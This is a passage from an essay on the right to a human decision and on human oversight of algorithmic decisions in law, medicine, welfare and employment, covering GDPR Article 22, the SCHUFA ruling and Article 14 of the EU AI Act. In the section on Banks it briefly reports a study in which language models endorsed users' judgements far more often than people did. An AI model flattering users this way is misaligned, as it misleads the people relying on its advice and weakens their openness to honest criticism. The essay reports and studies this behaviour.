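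Susienka accepts that some people might prefer an AI decision, particularly if they have experienced biased treatment, and she doesn't want to rule out giving them one. This concession makes her view more plausible, but it means the right is to have a human decision available, not to have one in every case.

The patient also needs a real choice. If the machine can see him today and a doctor can see him in five months, his choice reflects the wait more than his preferences. He may also want the machine for only part of the process. He might trust it to find the bleed, but want Ruth to discuss whether to operate and to be there when his family hears the news. Susienka objects to AI decisions partly because of how people learn of them, and a hospital could address that part of her objection without asking Ruth to check the scan.

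### The biased judge

A human judge may detain Black defendants more readily than white ones while sincerely believing that she bears the weight of every decision. A Black defendant who appears before her gets a human decision but not recognition respect. He might reasonably prefer software if it is fairer, but it may not be. Susienka points out that COMPAS has wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants.

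Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, criticise the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines are bound to improve on them. They think decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They are right that the judge's bias doesn't prove the software is better, but it does show that her being human isn't enough. The defendant needs a judge who can hear him fairly and a way to challenge her if she doesn't.

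### Huq's scepticism

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examines the possible foundations for such a right and finds none adequate. His article argues against the right, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of it. Huq focuses mainly on decisions that governments make in large numbers, such as those about welfare and bail.

Huq responds to the appeal to dignity. Someone claiming benefits may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and might dislike her, whereas a machine would feel no contempt for her. Huq thinks that in many cases people might keep more of their dignity if no human examined them. He suspects that the wish for a human decision may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may find automated decisions ordinary.

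This is a fair description of many welfare offices, but it compares machines with bad human treatment. An office could also give its staff more time and train them to be polite. His point about changing attitudes is weaker than it looks, because people can get used to being treated badly. Still, his argument shows that whether a human decision is more respectful depends partly on how officials behave.

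Another basis for the right is the chance to give reasons. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. An official who checked found the mistake. Huq argues that although her case seems to show why people need human review, we also have to count the other people who would appeal. Those with money or education might appeal more often than those with good cases, and the reviewer can't easily tell the two groups apart.

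Suppose a housing agency refuses 1,000 applications and 50 of the refusals are wrong. Thirty of the people wrongly refused appeal, as do 200 of the 950 refused correctly. If the reviewer reverses 80 per cent of the wrong refusals appealed and 15 per cent of the correct ones, she corrects 24 mistakes and makes 30 new ones. That might still be worthwhile if wrongly refusing a home does more harm than wrongly granting one. But Huq points out that a home granted by mistake could have gone to another family who needed it.

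He supports this with evidence from American sentencing. In 2005, the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This is a useful warning about discretion, but sentences can be consistent and still unjust, as they would have been if the guidelines were too harsh.

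Huq also denies that machine decisions lack reasons. People choose a system's goal, its training data and the features it considers, so in his view the reasons exist before the case begins. That argument works for a general policy, but a designer can't have had a reason to believe that somebody else's criminal record was Taylor's. She needs a way to say that the record isn't hers.

Huq would reply that the agency should fix its data for everybody instead of correcting cases one by one. He proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a system that is accurate, has sound data and meets legal standards of privacy, equality and fair procedure. Audits are better than appeals at finding a general fault, but an audit might show that 99 per cent of records are correct without helping Taylor, so she needs both audits and appeals. Her appeal might not need a human,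 though, if a machine could reliably tell apart two women with similar names.

In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese extends Huq's view, suggesting that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He notes that eBay settles many disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who have used its system are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. An automated benefits office might appeal to someone who would otherwise wait years for a hearing. But how people react to an automated decision about a used camera is a poor guide to how they would react to one that took away their liberty.

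Huq accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, including many that courts make. He also distinguishes predicting what someone will do from blaming them for what they have done, and thinks evidence about other people is less appropriate for blame. He and Susienka therefore disagree less about sentencing than their conclusions suggest. They disagree mainly about bail and welfare, which Huq mostly treats as prediction and Susienka sees as moments when one person has power over another.

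### Enhanced and assisted judges

A judge who takes modafinil before a long day of hearings is still a human decision-maker. She can listen to the defendant, change her mind and regret a mistake. If a memory implant let her keep every detail of his file in mind, he would probably get more of what Susienka thinks he deserves.

Radical enhancement is a harder case, because Susienka bases compassion partly on shared vulnerability. A judge who could no longer fall ill or feel afraid might struggle to understand a defendant's fear. But shared vulnerability can't be a strict requirement, since a wealthy judge who has never worried about rent already shares few of the defendant's vulnerabilities, and we expect her to use her imagination. A drug that made her indifferent to other people would threaten the right to a human decision more than one that made her far more intelligent.

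AI assistance can remove the human decision without changing the person. An assistant might summarise the defendant's file, then draft the judge's reasons, and finally suggest through an earpiece how to answer each of his objections. By then the judge would be much like the DeepMind employee who placed AlphaGo's stones. Hernández-Orallo and Vold would call her an extended "zombie".

A defendant has received a human decision if the judge could reject an AI assistant's advice because of something he told her, and could explain why without the assistant's help. This is true however much software she used. A judge who uses AI to search 10,000 pages may understand the case better than one who skims them.

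### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA case

The most important legal version of the right is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

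The right does not apply if automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. In those cases she has a right to a human response after the automated decision, but not to have a human make the initial decision.

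In guidance adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, or the review is only a "token gesture". A bank's decision would therefore still be based "solely" on automated processing if a clerk just approved whatever the software recommended.

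A second way out is to divide the decision between two companies. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, a woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data behind her score and erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

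The German court that referred the case saw that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have a right to an explanation that nobody could give her. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice closed this gap. According to the National Law Review, it held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), says that the score then has a "determining role" and that the regulation prohibits such decisions in principle. The court left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception. According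 to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court of Justice's first opportunity to interpret Article 22.

The ruling is valuable because it depends on how the lender uses the score rather than on who signs the refusal. But how "strongly" a lender relies on the score is hard to measure. A lender that refuses everyone with a low score may be copying SCHUFA, or it may have examined each applicant's finances and reached the same result, just as Ruth and Helen reached the same diagnoses through very different work. A regulator would learn more by finding applications where the score was clearly wrong and checking whether the lender noticed.

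American law has a similar test for criminal cases, which the GDPR doesn't cover. Huq quotes the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *Loomis* that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision. A judge who lets the score decide breaks this rule, but she might never be caught if she writes two paragraphs of her own instead of just reading out the score.

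A system planned by Nevada's unemployment agency shows how hard it is to draw the line between human and automated decisions. According to a report by the journalist Todd Feathers, quoted in AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), AI would read the transcript and evidence from an appeal and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would review. The agency aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who agreed with the recommendation would sign the document, while one who disagreed would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy.

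The referee has the authority and competence to change the ruling, so her review is formally more than a token gesture. Five minutes might be enough if she had conducted the hearing and already formed a view, but otherwise she would barely have time to read the transcript. Investigating disagreements may help the agency improve its system, but it also lets a tired referee avoid trouble by signing. The agency could reduce that pressure by also investigating a random sample of agreements.

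### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The stated aim of human oversight in the EU's AI Act is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025, *AI and Human Oversight*). The oversight requirement is mainly a safety rule, and the person affected doesn't have to ask for it.

Article 14 puts most of the work on the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit and the courts. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing it must be able to do the following:

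- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

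The list is sensible, but most of it concerns what an overseer can do. Even if a developer supplies an override button and a warning about automation bias, Ruth may still have only ten seconds per scan. Awareness of that bias is a particularly modest goal, since training did not protect the Pakistani doctors from planted errors. The Act also sets no minimum share of mistakes an overseer must catch.

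McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says exactly who the human in the loop is, how companies should comply or how anyone will enforce the rule. She adds that workplaces often penalise the person who overrides the system. Her first complaint is a little unfair, because a law that covers both hospitals and banks can't name a job title. Her point about penalties is more serious, because a right to override is little use to an employee whose manager counts her overrides as delays.

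These duties do not apply yet. For systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit, the EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need safety approval, including many medical devices, the date has moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Ruth's diagnostic model would probably fall into the second group. The delay gives developers time to test whether people can really oversee their systems, though Article 14 does not specifically require an experiment with planted errors.

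### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain and California

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

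This makes token human review harder to defend, because the test is now in the statute and not just in guidance. But the same Act also lets British organisations automate many significant decisions without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. For a British loan applicant, the right to a human decision has therefore become mostly a right to have a human intervene after a refusal.

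That may be a reasonable exchange for a loan, which a bank can still grant a week later. It is less suitable when the harm is immediate or when, as in Michigan, people may never see the notice they need to answer.

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. He supported its aim but thought its restrictions were too broad. In 2026, legislators proposed a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone.

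Such a ban depends heavily on the word "alone". If software sends a warehouse manager the names of 40 workers with low productivity scores and he dismisses them all with one click, a human has technically taken part. The vetoed bill addressed this well. If an employer relied primarily on the software's output, a human reviewer would have had to examine other relevant evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluations or the worker's personnel file. The manager might then discover that one of the 40 was slow because she had been training new staff.

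A duty to look at other evidence is easier to enforce than a duty to think, because an inspector can check which files the manager opened and when. Opening the files doesn't guarantee that he considered the worker fairly. But if he spent eight seconds on each name and opened nothing, he would have trouble claiming that he made the decision himself.

### Green's criticism

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these can do harm even when officials follow them. The first of his two main criticisms is that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić). The experiments on reviewers mostly support this, although the Wisconsin bail judge is an important exception.

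His second criticism is that the rules legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency that wants to use a doubtful system can tell its critics that a human will check every case. This makes a system that people might otherwise have rejected seem safe enough to adopt. If it later harms someone, the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake, and that official becomes Elish's crumple zone.

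Michigan settled its class action by promising human involvement, although its fraud findings had often been wrong even when a human took part. If the state had changed nothing else, the settlement could have made a bad system look respectable.

Green wants to move from human oversight to institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives could then review the plan and reject it. Before telling patients that a doctor checks every scan, the hospital would have to plant errors in the model's output and publish how many Ruth and her colleagues caught.

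The obvious objection is that nobody had to prove that unaided human decisions work. If an agency's officials wrongly refuse one applicant in five, a long approval process could delay a system that makes fewer mistakes. Huq mentions a case in which resistance to an algorithm probably did this kind of harm. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes, and the people who chose where to look instead found far fewer of them.

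The evidence in Flint favoured the tool, however, so the case doesn't count against asking for evidence. It suggests that agencies should have to test the existing human process too. Green's proposal also has little bearing on Susienka's argument. A judge who never improves on a risk score would fail Green's test as a safeguard, but a defendant might still be entitled to have her sentence him. The court should then say that this is why she is there, and not claim that she makes the score safe.

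### Relations among people

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) agrees that oversight often fails but thinks the usual diagnosis is too narrow, because researchers and regulators tend to focus on one person and one AI system. She argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people. She draws on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interactions and isn't simply something an individual has.

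She first discusses relationships between colleagues. Ruth might normally ask Helen to look at an ambiguous scan. If the model gives a probability of 94 per cent, she may feel no need to ask, and both doctors lose a chance to learn. Chatbots could make this worse by being agreeable. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did, and users preferred and trusted the models that did this. A doctor who gets used to this agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to take.

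The people who use a system also have relationships with those who build it. Banks wants developers to study how professionals work together, not just interview a few experts, and wants professionals to help choose data and monitor the system. If Ruth notices that the model misreads scans from one machine and tells a developer, the developer might correct all the errors, so that she doesn't have to correct each one herself for years.

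Banks's theory explains some things that tests of individuals miss. For example, a doctor might catch only half of the planted errors when she works alone, but many more if she can easily ask a colleague. The theory is also harder to turn into law, because a regulator can check whether a system has a stop button more easily than whether the doctors on a ward are comfortable disagreeing with one another. Close colleagues can also share mistaken beliefs, and two doctors who have both seen the model's answer may just reassure each other.

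These are reasons to test her approach alongside Green's, and the two are quite compatible. A hospital could plant the same errors in a model's output on two wards. Doctors on one ward would discuss doubtful cases before seeing the output, while doctors on the other would work alone. If the first ward caught more errors without rejecting more correct diagnoses, the hospital would have evidence that the relationships helped.

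Banks also includes the relationship between professionals and the people their decisions affect. A patient can tell Ruth that he takes blood thinners, and Catherine Taylor could have said at once that the criminal record belonged to someone else. An institution that wants to use what these people know has to let them speak to someone with the time to check what they say and the power to act on it before the decision takes effect.
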